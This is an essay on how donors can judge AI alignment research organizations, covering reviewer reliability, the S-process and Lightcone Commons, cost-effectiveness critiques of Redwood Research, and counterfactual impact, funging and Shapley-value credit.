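MIRI's reviewers disagreed about some papers, but reviewers often disagree even in large, established fields. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no more alike than two scores for different applications. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, and reviewers might agree more about a mix of good and bad ones.

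Peer reviewers' scores have some relation to results. *Big names or big ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar records, career stages and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the data for projects that had scored in the top 20%. Among these, the scores poorly predicted which projects would be most productive. Reviewers can probably separate strong proposals from weak ones, but are bad at ranking the strong ones.

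The evidence is less clear on how close a reviewer should be to the work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 142 researchers to evaluate 150 medical research proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to very novel ones. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li found that NIH reviewers were better informed about work related to their own but also biased in its favor, and that the benefit of their knowledge outweighed the harm from their bias. A specialist may therefore be too harsh or too kind, and a donor can't correct for this without knowing which.

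More reviewers help if they make different mistakes. If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is r, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between reviewers' scores is 0.2, one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.2, the average of four has 0.5 and the average of eight has 0.67. Most of the papers in the MIRI review had four reviewers. These reliability figures assume that reviewers' errors are independent, so they don't account for a bias that all the reviewers share.

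### The S-process

Open Philanthropy's advisors tried to reach a common view of MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a system in which evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, can go on disagreeing. It calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process". Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and accounts by participants describe roughly the following steps:

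1. Evaluators look through the applications, declare conflicts of interest and investigate the applications that interest them.
2. For each application they assess, they draw a curve of the value of each further dollar. In the simplest version, they state the value of the first dollar and the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing.
3. They read each other's notes, discuss them and revise their curves. In at least one round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had them vote on which topics to discuss first.
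4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to express how much it values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. Software distributes the budget in small steps of, say, $1,000. It gives each step to the evaluator whom the funder values most at that point, and passes it on to the application that this evaluator values most. Then it recalculates the values and repeats.
6. The funder makes final adjustments.

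Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts five evaluators equally, so each directs $60,000. One evaluator rates a small theory group very highly, but the other four think it is worthless. All five see some value in an interpretability group. Assume that the value each evaluator places on an additional dollar to a group falls linearly to zero as the group's funding grows.

| Illustrative figures | Theory group | Interpretability group |
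|---|---|---|
| Value of the first dollar to one evaluator | 10 | 4 |
| Value of the first dollar to each of the other four | 0 | 8 |
| Amount at which another dollar is worth nothing | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Grant under the S-process | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Grant if the funder averages the five curves | about $7,000 | about $293,000 |

The enthusiast spends the whole $60,000 on the theory group, and the other four can stop this only by persuasion. This is intentional, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund generally prefers projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone wants to fund. This approach suits an agenda that few people understand, because a skeptical majority can't outvote the one evaluator who has studied it, but it also lets a mediocre group get funded by impressing only one person.

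In 2024 the fund had twelve evaluators, divided among a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. MIRI's $54,000 came entirely from the Freedom Track, and Timaeus's $343,000 entirely from the Main Track. The fund also created a "synthetic mean" evaluator by averaging everyone's curves. This evaluator's allocation included $38,000 for the Alignment Research Center but nothing for MIRI or Timaeus. That may mean the average evaluator thought less of them, or that other evaluators had already given them enough. A grant from this fund therefore doesn't show that all twelve evaluators favored the recipient.

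### A difficult year, and a new version

The 2026 round had about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a post by one of the evaluators, complains that the work took far more than the promised 30 hours, that the software had many bugs, and that applicants had to wait five months. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied that evaluators had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50. Even if an evaluator spent all 30 hours on those 50, each application would get 36 minutes, which is very little for an agenda like the one Dewey studied for 100 hours. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times that, and still felt short of time.

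Some evaluators also had trouble turning their opinions into curves. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes an experienced evaluator whose first curves gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The evaluator changed some of them after a colleague objected. A participant who may have been that evaluator thought the original figures made more sense in context. *SFF is very suboptimal* still concludes that the fund's decisions were moderately good, and probably achieved over half of what a better system could have with the same budget.

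An applicant can receive a favorable evaluation and still lose a grant for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company can decline to handle a grant, most likely when it believes the risks outweigh the benefits. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company had not handled some of the grants they recommended. The company consulted a panel of nine outside organizations about 30 to 35 disputed grants, but the panel had no power to decide. Manifund reports that in October the fund withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth because of his public statements.

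Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, an adaptation of the S-process, in July 2026. Several funders can use it at once, and they see nearly all the evaluations before deciding how much to give. If two evaluators want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. They receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. Manifund lists fifteen evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, who led MIRI during the 2016 review.

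Letting evaluators specialize should give each application more attention, but it could leave an obscure agenda with no evaluators, or only ones who already like it. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026) raises another worry, that evaluators who compete for funders' trust will recommend whatever the funders want to support. Habryka answers that evaluators with different worldviews criticize each other, while a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front. Lightcone Commons had published no results from its first round by November 1, 2026, so outsiders can't yet tell which effect is stronger.

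### How to review a small agenda

An evaluator can start by finding at least two reviewers who accept the agenda's premises and two who reject them, preferably with no job or grant that depends on the outcome. The reviewers should state their position before they read anything. The most useful findings go against a reviewer's sympathies, such as a believer's view that the theorems are shallow or a skeptic's view that they are excellent. It also helps to record everyone who declined to review, because a single enthusiastic review means much less if nine other people had no interest.

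Each reviewer should then answer two questions separately: whether success would help to make AI safe, and whether this group is likely to succeed. Suppose a believer in the agenda puts the chance that success would help at 30% and a skeptic puts it at 3%, but both give the group a 50% chance of success. Their overall estimates are 15% and 1.5%, and they differ only because the two reviewers disagree about how likely success is to help. Another expert on the proofs wouldn't resolve that disagreement, so the donor should spend the time examining the argument for the agenda instead.

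Reviewers should submit their scores and reasons before they see anyone else's. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2022) studied 369 evaluators who judged 97 research projects. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Discussion is still worthwhile because a specialist may correct a misunderstanding, but the donor should keep both the original and revised scores.

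Before the review, the donor should ask the organization what the reviewers will probably conclude if the work is strong, and what they will conclude if it is weak. If the answers are the same, as MIRI's were, the donor needs a different test, perhaps with fewer papers and several long conversations between each reviewer and the researchers. The organization and the reviewers should also make dated predictions with probabilities, for example that the group will solve a named problem within two years, or that researchers elsewhere will use one of its results. Open Philanthropy's condition for renewing MIRI's grant was a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, which was too vague for outsiders to check.

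A full review like this makes sense for a grant of $1.5 million a year but not for a donation of $20,000. A small donor can ask the organization whether an earlier funder commissioned reviews, and read those. For example, Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of three of MIRI's papers. Anyone considering a similar agenda can see from them which objections came from the reviewers' premises and which from the mathematics.

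## Comparing research output with money spent

A donor can learn from a good review whether an organization's research is strong, but also needs to know whether it was worth the cost. One excellent paper a year would be a very good result for a group that spends $300,000 but a disappointing one for a group that spends $10 million.

### Larks's annual reviews

From 2016 to 2021, a writer known as Larks published a yearly review that tried to make this comparison across the field. Larks read the papers each organization produced that year, commented on many of them, and compared the output with the organization's budget to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness. Larks focused on papers partly because they are easier to measure than outreach, and partly because Larks expected safety work to succeed by persuading AI researchers.

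Larks also estimated how urgently each organization needed money. The 2018 review used this formula:

years of reserves = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget − annual funding already committed)

An organization with $3 million in hand, an annual budget of $2 million and $500,000 a year in committed funding would have two years of reserves. Larks thought one year of reserves gave an organization plenty of time to raise more, so donations to this one could wait.

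A donor could use the reviews to spot an organization that had published little for its size, or one that didn't need money yet. Comparisons between agendas were much less reliable. Larks was unsure how to weigh research on the safety of current systems against theoretical work like MIRI's, and without a way to do that, nobody can say which gives more for the money. Larks knew that judging organizations on past output favors older ones, but thought this was right because new organizations should get their money from people who know them well.

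Larks couldn't always see both an organization's research and its finances. In 2018 MIRI had budgeted $4.8 million for the next year but had published almost nothing, because it had decided to keep most results private. In 2021 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had plenty of papers but couldn't share its finances. Larks also rarely criticized bad work openly, despite believing the field produced a lot of it. By 2021 Larks had so many conflicts of interest that readers were to assume one for every organization.

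Larks's reviews could omit small agendas entirely. One reader noticed that they had twice left out infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning from Vanessa Kosoy's agenda, although MIRI counted it among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks agreed that it perhaps belonged in the review.

Nobody seems to have taken over all of Larks's work. Arb Research's 2025 review covers far more work and estimates how many people work on each agenda, but doesn't compare output with budgets. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere tried to estimate the impact of several organizations that Larks mostly hadn't covered, but couldn't get figures that would let him rank them. One of these organizations studies how to feed people after a global disaster. Its model gave a 95% chance that an extra dollar for its work did more good than an extra dollar for AI safety, but only about 50% with Sempere's inputs.

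### The 2023 critique of Redwood Research

The most detailed public attempt to compare one alignment organization's output with its cost is *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), about Redwood Research. Its anonymous authors included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience. They thought signing it would harm their careers. They showed Redwood a draft before publishing.

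They counted just over $21 million in funding since Redwood started in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1.27 million, and nearly all the rest came from Open Philanthropy, whose personal and board ties to Redwood also worried them. About $14 million was for Redwood's own work, and the other $7 million was for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several organizations.

Over two years, Redwood had employed between 6 and 15 full-time researchers, with 10 at the time of the critique. About ten people had left, and the organization had made two major changes to its research. It had two papers accepted at conferences. Some of the people behind the critique had also seen unpublished Redwood research and thought it generally worse than the published work.

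The critics concluded that Redwood had produced several useful results, but too few and not good enough for the money and staff time. They thought Redwood's best paper was no more impressive than one written mainly by two independent researchers or another by two doctoral students. They also compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year. They estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times CHAI's funding and didn't think it produced 3.5 times as much.

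In a later comment, the critics estimated that Redwood could have done at least as much research of equal quality for $4–8 million over two years. They thought 25–30% of its spending had gone to expanding projects before it had a clear agenda. They also thought one more senior researcher, at $200,000–300,000, could have prevented some mistakes.

Those reasons don't fully explain the estimate. On a budget of $14 million, the premature growth would account for $3.5–4.2 million, but the estimate implies a saving of $6–10 million. The rest would have to come from avoiding mistakes. The low end of the estimate, $4 million, looks especially doubtful because ten researchers earning $200,000 each would cost that much over two years, before Redwood paid for computing, managers or an office. That salary is the middle of the range the critics gave for Redwood's less senior engineers.

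### How the comparator changes the verdict

The ratio of 3.5 to 1 appears to include the money for Constellation, which CHAI had no equivalent of. It is also calculated as if Redwood's grants covered two years. Open Philanthropy gave $9.42 million through four grants in 2021, but the $10.7 million it recommended in August 2022 was meant to last 18 months. If a third of the 2022 grant went to Constellation, Redwood had about $4.8 million a year for its own work.

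| Basis of comparison | Redwood, per year | CHAI, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funding, including Constellation | about $10.5M | $3M | 3.5 |
| Redwood's own work, $14M over two years | $7M | $3M | 2.3 |
| Redwood's own work, at the rate of the 2022 grant | $4.8M | $3M | 1.6 |
| Per researcher: $7M for 10 people, against CHAI's 24 | $700,000 | $125,000 | 5.6 |
| Per researcher: $4.8M for 10 people, against 12 at CHAI | about $480,000 | $250,000 | 1.9 |

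The last row uses 12 people because only about half of CHAI's researchers worked on topics relevant to extreme risks from AI. It divides all of CHAI's money among those 12, which makes Redwood look better by comparison. If they used only half of the money, the cost per researcher would still be $125,000.

Higher pay accounts for some of the gap. The critics put the salary of an academic researcher in the area at $40,000–50,000, which they later said was the rate for doctoral students. Paying ten people $200,000 each instead of $45,000 adds $1.55 million a year, more than a third of the $4 million difference in the second row. A funder could avoid this cost by funding a university instead, but not by asking Redwood to be more efficient. Redwood looks cheap compared with a company, where the critics estimated that similar researchers earned $200,000–500,000.

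A grant can also be a poor estimate of a group's budget. The critics mentioned that Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley had ten researchers and a grant of $1.1 million over three years. That is about $37,000 per researcher per year, which wouldn't cover a doctoral student's pay, so the group almost certainly had other income.

Readers also suggested comparisons with organizations outside alignment research. One pointed out that startups typically raise about $2 million for their first year or two and then about $10 million for the next stage, so Redwood had received a lot of money early. Another described a health charity in Uganda that had 43 staff and spent a total of $104,000 in a year. That comparison may matter to a donor choosing between causes, but it gives almost no evidence about whether Redwood's research could have cost less.

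When the critique appeared at the end of March 2023, more than half of the 18-month grant was also probably still unspent. If Redwood had spent the rest of its funding, its own work up to then had cost about $10 million instead of $14 million.

### The replies

Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, worried that the critics' method would make any ambitious research program look bad, especially early on. When such a project fails, critics can nearly always explain why the failure was predictable. People had advised Steinhardt against many of the projects that later became his most successful. He thought Redwood had chosen an interesting problem for its first project but had taken several months to abandon approaches it could have ruled out in one or two. The critics agreed that the choice of problem wasn't the mistake and revised their text to say so.

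Steinhardt's objection limits how much a poor start should change a donor's mind. Suppose 60% of strong groups and 85% of mediocre ones have a disappointing first two years. A donor who initially gave a group a 30% chance of being strong should lower that to only 23% after such a start.

Sempere objected to a different part of the argument. Although the critics had shown that a few people did similar work for far less than $20 million, they hadn't shown how Open Philanthropy could have bought better research with that money. A funder may occasionally find a brilliant student who needs very little money but be unable to find many more.

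The comparison with the best outside papers has the same weakness. The critics chose those papers from the whole field and didn't count the cost of researchers who had tried and produced nothing as good. Suppose an independent researcher costs $100,000 a year and one in 50 writes such a paper each year. If the funder can't tell in advance which one it will be, it has to pay all 50, so each paper costs it $5 million.

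The critics replied to Sempere that Open Philanthropy could have given more to two other nonprofits and several academic groups, or given 20 early-career researchers about $100,000 each for a year and then backed the most successful. Neel Nanda, whose paper was one of the two the critics had compared with Redwood's, doubted that many people were ready to do good work on such grants, particularly without mentors.

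The critics also corrected their claim that Redwood had received much more than any other nonprofit laboratory Open Philanthropy funded, after a reader reminded them of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. They made it clearer that a third of the $21 million was for Constellation after Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, complained that people were using the full figure. Thomas accepted that Redwood's output was too low, but he thought most of its expected value came from futures in which it would produce more per dollar than it had so far.

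### What happened to Redwood afterward

After the critique, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $5.3 million in general support. A list of Open Philanthropy's grants shows a separate $3 million for Constellation, so people who later compare Redwood's output with its cost no longer need to guess how much of the money went to the Constellation office.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt explain that Redwood began in mid-2021 with six or seven staff and planned to double its technical staff every six months. It reached about 20 people in 2022, counting interns. By the time it wrote its first paper on AI control, in 2023, it had four full-time staff, and its leaders were seriously considering closing it and joining AI companies. At one point only Shlegeris and Greenblatt were left. Redwood had grown back to 12 employees when they recorded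 the podcast, about five months before its release.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving recommended a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood, citing its record of pioneering important research agendas. The grant comes to about $35 million a year, five times the $7 million in the critics' figures.

The critics were largely right about the early years. Shlegeris now calls the growth plan foolish and thinks Redwood should have worked out what it wanted to do before hiring. Both leaders think it should probably have skipped its second main line of research. But a donor who had predicted Redwood's future from its output in 2021 to 2023 would have badly underestimated it. The critics were more careful, and said they were cautiously optimistic about its future.

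Redwood's later success doesn't show that the early money was well spent. Redwood developed AI control with a very small staff, which suggests it hadn't needed to grow so large. But Greenblatt first came to Redwood to help with its training course and went on to lead much of its best-known research, so some of the early spending had a benefit that nobody could have seen by counting papers in March 2023.

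The size of the 2026 grant is also weak evidence on its own, because it came from the same funder that the critics thought had been too generous. And Redwood is only one case; after MIRI's poor review in 2016, its next major research program largely failed. A donor who sees a poor early record should ask what the organization has changed and how soon the change should show in its work.

### Grading old grants

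A funder is less likely to judge grants too early if it waits a few years and then grades all its grants from one period. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) did this for 23 grants, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. The fund mostly made small, speculative grants.

| Sempere's grade | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
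| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The top two rows contain 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. Sempere described the success rate as 30–40% and found it disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that makes risky grants. If all six grants with little information succeeded, the success rate by number of grants would be 74%.

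Sempere spent little time on each grant, mostly searching the web and two forums. At first he tended to treat a lack of public output as a sign of failure. After following up on some of the grants, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He later estimated that the review contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

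The grades measure success against expectations, so a modest project can get a higher grade than a more valuable one that fell short of higher expectations. One of the top grades went to Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents per view. The main reason to fund the videos was to encourage people to become researchers or donors, but Sempere couldn't tell whether anyone had.

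Sempere published only two of the individual assessments, because a wrong or harsh assessment could hurt a grantee who had taken a reasonable risk. So donors can learn something about the fund's judgment but very little about most of its grantees. Grantees who had experience with the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, which is useful to anyone considering a new group.

Funders more often describe how particular grants turned out. *Regranting in 2026* follows up grants made through Manifund, including $335,000 in 2023 for Apollo Research. Apollo was then a new organization of eight people, and it went on to build early tests for scheming by AI systems. Such examples show that small early grants can go to organizations that later do well. To estimate how often this happens, a donor would also need to know about the grants that failed.

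### What each measure leaves out

Anyone comparing output with cost has to decide what counts as output. In *Evaluating Productivity*, Ronald Kostoff argues that publications, patents and citations can supplement expert review but can't replace it. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks science does better when people evaluate it in many different ways than when they rely on a single measure, however well designed.

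Papers are the easiest output to count. Redwood produced two conference papers with its first $14 million, or one per $7 million. The critics contrasted this with a Berkeley robotics group that published 30 papers in 2022, although they thought only five were as good as Redwood's. The work that Redwood considered its most significant had appeared only on a forum. The critics thought that writing up research usually takes 10–20% of a project's time, so a group that skips this may save money but look less productive. Some output isn't written. When Larks reviewed Ought, one of Ought's founders had to explain that Elicit, its AI research assistant, was also a test of a safer way to train powerful systems.

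Citations show whether other researchers noticed a paper, but they take years to accumulate and depend on how many people work in the same area. Even if every other full-time researcher on the learning-theoretic agenda relied on a paper, that would be only two people.

AI companies' use of a method is closer to what a donor wants, but companies don't always disclose which methods they use, and they may adopt one because it improves a product. They also can't use methods designed for systems that don't exist yet. When Redwood's leaders considered closing it, they thought the best way to get AI control adopted was to work inside the companies. If that had worked, a review of Redwood's output would have shown the closure but probably not most of the benefit.

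Training can matter as much as research. By 2023 the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center had hired three employees through Redwood's courses and other programs, and was trying out two more. That made Redwood its largest source of recruits. Some of them might have entered the field anyway, and other programs may count the same people among their own results. The drawbacks of training are also easy to overlook. Redwood brought in 30 to 50 junior researchers for one short program, and the critics heard that many of the researchers' projects failed for lack of guidance.

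Unpublished work is the hardest to credit fairly. Greenblatt spent a long time studying how small language models make predictions and never published most of what he found. Shlegeris believes this gave him a better understanding of language models than most specialists have, but an outsider has no way to check. Larks faced the same problem with MIRI. Donors who fund secret research on trust may get nothing for their money, but refusing to fund it gives researchers a reason to publish results that could be dangerous. Larks suggested that large donors could read the private work and tell smaller ones whether it deserved support.

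Abandoned research directions usually count as zero output, although a group that shows an approach doesn't work can save others years of effort. Redwood gave up its second line of research partly because its own tests showed that several published explanations of how models work, including some it had believed, were much worse than they looked. Any group can describe a failure as a useful lesson, so a donor can ask for a list of every direction the organization has dropped, with what each one cost, how long the group continued after the first bad results, and whether anyone else changed their plans because of what it learned.

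## Estimating what a grant changes

A grant to an organization that does excellent research cheaply can still be a poor use of a donor's money if someone else would have paid for the same work. The donor therefore has to estimate the grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would happen without it.

### What would have happened anyway

An estimate of what a grant changes depends on whether others would have given the money, what the organization would have cut without it, and what its staff would have done instead. It also depends on whether someone else would have produced the same result, and how much later.

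Replacement funding is money that others would have given if this funder had not. Small and unusual projects are less likely to find it. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund argued that it was the most obvious and sometimes the only place to apply for much technical safety research, and that other funders often took 6 to 24 months to start funding a new area. The fund was asking for donations at the time, so it had a reason to stress this. The field has gained several large funders since, but most don't take general applications.

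An organization that loses a grant rarely closes. If its leaders choose sensibly, they drop their least valuable project, so the grant was worth only as much as that project. GiveWell (2021) gives an invented example in which a charity can spend $1 million on bed nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives, and then $2 million in other areas, saving 250. The average cost of saving a life is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life. In a small theory group, the last $200,000 might pay for a new hire, while the founder whose proofs impressed the reviewers would have kept working without it.

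When Redwood's leaders considered closing, they expected to join AI companies and promote AI control from inside. A grant that kept Redwood open therefore changed only whether they did that work outside a company or inside one. For other people, the alternative to a grant is further from the research. Manifund (2026) describes a $7,200 grant that paid for Rob Long to research AI consciousness for five weeks when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs.

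If another group would have reached the same result later, the grant only made it arrive sooner. Suppose a result is worth 60 units today and loses 12 units with each year of delay, because companies will soon build the systems it concerns. The grant adds 12 units if a rival would have found the result a year later, and all 60 if nobody would have found it within five years. Delays are probably short in sparse coding, where many groups use the same tools, and long on an agenda with three researchers. They may be getting shorter everywhere. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that the best AI systems can now make nontrivial progress in theory, so a newcomer to an obscure agenda may catch up faster than before.

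### Room for more funding

Room for more funding is how much more an organization could spend before the value of each further dollar falls below the funder's bar. GiveWell, for example, doesn't count work a charity could do with more money if that work falls short of GiveWell's bar. So the same organization can have a lot of room by one funder's bar and none by another's.

Suppose an alignment group has already raised enough to pay its present staff and has three further plans:

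| Illustrative plan | Cost | Value per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hire two researchers it has already interviewed | $500,000 | 8 |
| Buy more computing | $300,000 | 5 |
| Open a second office | $1,200,000 | 2 |

A funder with a bar of 4 would see $800,000 of room for more funding. If its bar fell to 2, it would see $2 million, even though the group hadn't changed.

An organization that has just received a large grant may still be able to use more money well. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to provide nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at about 16 times GiveWell's benchmark for value per dollar. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* suggests thinking of such a grant as setting a price, meaning that the work in that country is now fully funded at 16 times the benchmark. If the foundation's next project were worth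 12 times the benchmark, it would still be at double GiveWell's bar for funding. When an alignment group receives a large grant, a donor should likewise ask what the group would do with the next $100,000.

The answer also depends on what the large funder does next. If Coefficient plans to cover whatever a group can't raise elsewhere, a $50,000 donation frees $50,000 for Coefficient to spend on another grant. The donor has in effect given to Coefficient's general budget. Someone who trusts Coefficient's judgment may not mind, but someone who chose the group because they disagree with Coefficient has achieved very little.

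### Money that a grant displaces or attracts

GiveWell calls displacing other funders' money "funging" and attracting it "leverage." GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares two places where Malaria Consortium gives children preventive drugs during peak malaria season. GiveWell estimated that if it didn't fund the program, the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would was 20% in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It also estimated that money freed at the Global Fund, one of those two funders, does about 14% as much good as money spent on the program.

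If that 14% applies to both funders, each dollar in Sokoto keeps about 83% of its apparent value (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.14), while each dollar in Togo keeps about 44% (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14). This would make Togo about half as cost-effective even if the program worked equally well in both places. Overall, GiveWell estimated that the program was 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, so other differences mattered too.

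When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a GiveWell employee replied that such figures are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell talks to officials, other funders and experts before guessing, and publishes ranges as well as single numbers. An alignment donor will usually have less information to base a guess on.

Displacement can also change what another funder buys. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the $276 million grant will buy 92 million nets, but only about 46 million more nets will reach people than would have without it. GiveWell expected the Global Fund to spend about $115 million either way, but the grant lets it spend all of that money on delivering nets instead of splitting it between buying and delivering them. The grant costs $3 per net bought but $6 per additional net, and GiveWell uses the $6 figure.

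When a grant attracts other money, the estimate needs the opposite adjustment. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the hypothetical example of a charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money, so the charity's spending saves an additional 750.

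| Method | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs equally (GiveWell in 2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count half of the government's costs (2014–16) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved (from 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

GiveWell thinks the last method best reflects what the charity changes. If a grant helps an alignment group win a bigger grant from a second funder, a donor can apply this method by subtracting the value of what that funder would otherwise have done with its money. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* applies the same reasoning to new projects in general, crediting each only with the improvement over whatever its donors would have supported instead. Most donors to alignment groups would probably have given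 to other work on AI safety, so the amount to subtract is often large.

### When the weaker group is the better grant

These adjustments can reverse a ranking. Suppose a donor is choosing between two groups that need the same amount. A grant to the weaker group adds 60 units of value if nobody else would pay, and a grant to the stronger group adds 90. If someone else would have paid, the grant frees that funder's money for something worth 30 units. With p as the chance of replacement funding:

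value of the grant = (1 − p) × value if nobody else pays + p × value of the freed money

| Illustrative figures | Weaker group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody else pays | 60 | 90 |
| Chance of replacement funding | 10% | 90% |
| Value of the money freed elsewhere | 30 | 30 |
| Expected value of the grant | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57 | 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 = 36 |

The donor should fund the weaker group, purely because it has fewer places to get money. Having few funders can raise the impact of a grant, but it is not evidence about the quality of the research.

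The donor doesn't need a precise estimate of p to choose. Funding the stronger group is the better choice as long as its chance of replacement funding is below 55%, so a donor who believes the chance is between 70% and 95% can stop investigating.

More seriously, other donors may be making the same calculation. If two funders each expect the other to support the stronger group, both give to the weaker one, and the stronger group gets nothing. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls this "funder chicken" and says it slows fundraising. One commenter on the post recalled reading that evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund were less likely to support a project if they thought Coefficient would. The commenter proposed that a large funder who later supports a project repay the small funder who supported it first, which would remove the reason to wait.

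A funder can also promise to pay only if nobody else does. In 2025, after cuts in American aid, GiveWell gave such guarantees to keep malaria campaigns on schedule until the US government restored its funding. In the example above, a donor who guaranteed the stronger group's budget would pay only 10% of the time, and would then add the full 90 units. If the donor gave the money to the weaker group the other 90% of the time, the plan would add about 60 units on average, slightly more than the 57 from funding the weaker group right away. This works only if the weaker group can wait and other funders don't withdraw when they hear of the guarantee.

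### Sharing the credit

Some writers would replace the counterfactual with the Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit that averages each party's added value over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose a team can produce a result worth 1 with money from either of two funders, A and B. The result becomes possible once the team and at least one funder have joined, and the party whose joining makes the result possible gets the credit for that order.

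| Order of joining | Who makes the result possible |
|---|---|
| Team, A, B | A |
| Team, B, A | B |
| A, team, B | Team |
| B, team, A | Team |
| A, B, team | Team |
| B, A, team | Team |

The team gets the credit in four of the six orders and each funder in one, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Under a plain counterfactual, the team gets 1, because nothing happens without it, and each funder gets 0, because the other would have paid.

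Now suppose B doesn't exist. The result requires both the team and A, so each has a counterfactual impact of 1. Each joins last in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

| | Team | Funder A | Funder B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two funders, counterfactual | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two funders, Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| One funder, counterfactual | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
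| One funder, Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1 |

By either method A gets more credit when B is missing, although the team has done exactly the same work.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues that donors who maximize their counterfactual impact can get a worse result overall. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they support the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needs both donors. Each would therefore prefer it to a separate project, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total instead of 15. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximize Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

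Counterfactual estimates can also assign no credit to anyone. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value assigns each of them half the credit.

Sempere also used Shapley values to estimate Open Philanthropy's share of the credit for 500 imaginary projects. When it was the only funder and could pay for 450 of them, its share was half the total impact. When it could pay for 250 and ten smaller foundations could pay for 20 each, its share was about 8%, or less than 1% if a few projects accounted for most of the value.

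Critics of the essay replied that sharing credit is a poor way to decide what to do when others have already decided. If the first donor has irrevocably paid $1,000 toward the joint project, the second can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. Dividing the credit for the joint project gives the second donor 7.5 units, which wrongly favors the separate project. A defender answered that a proper Shapley calculation would treat the first payment as fixed and recommend completing the joint project.

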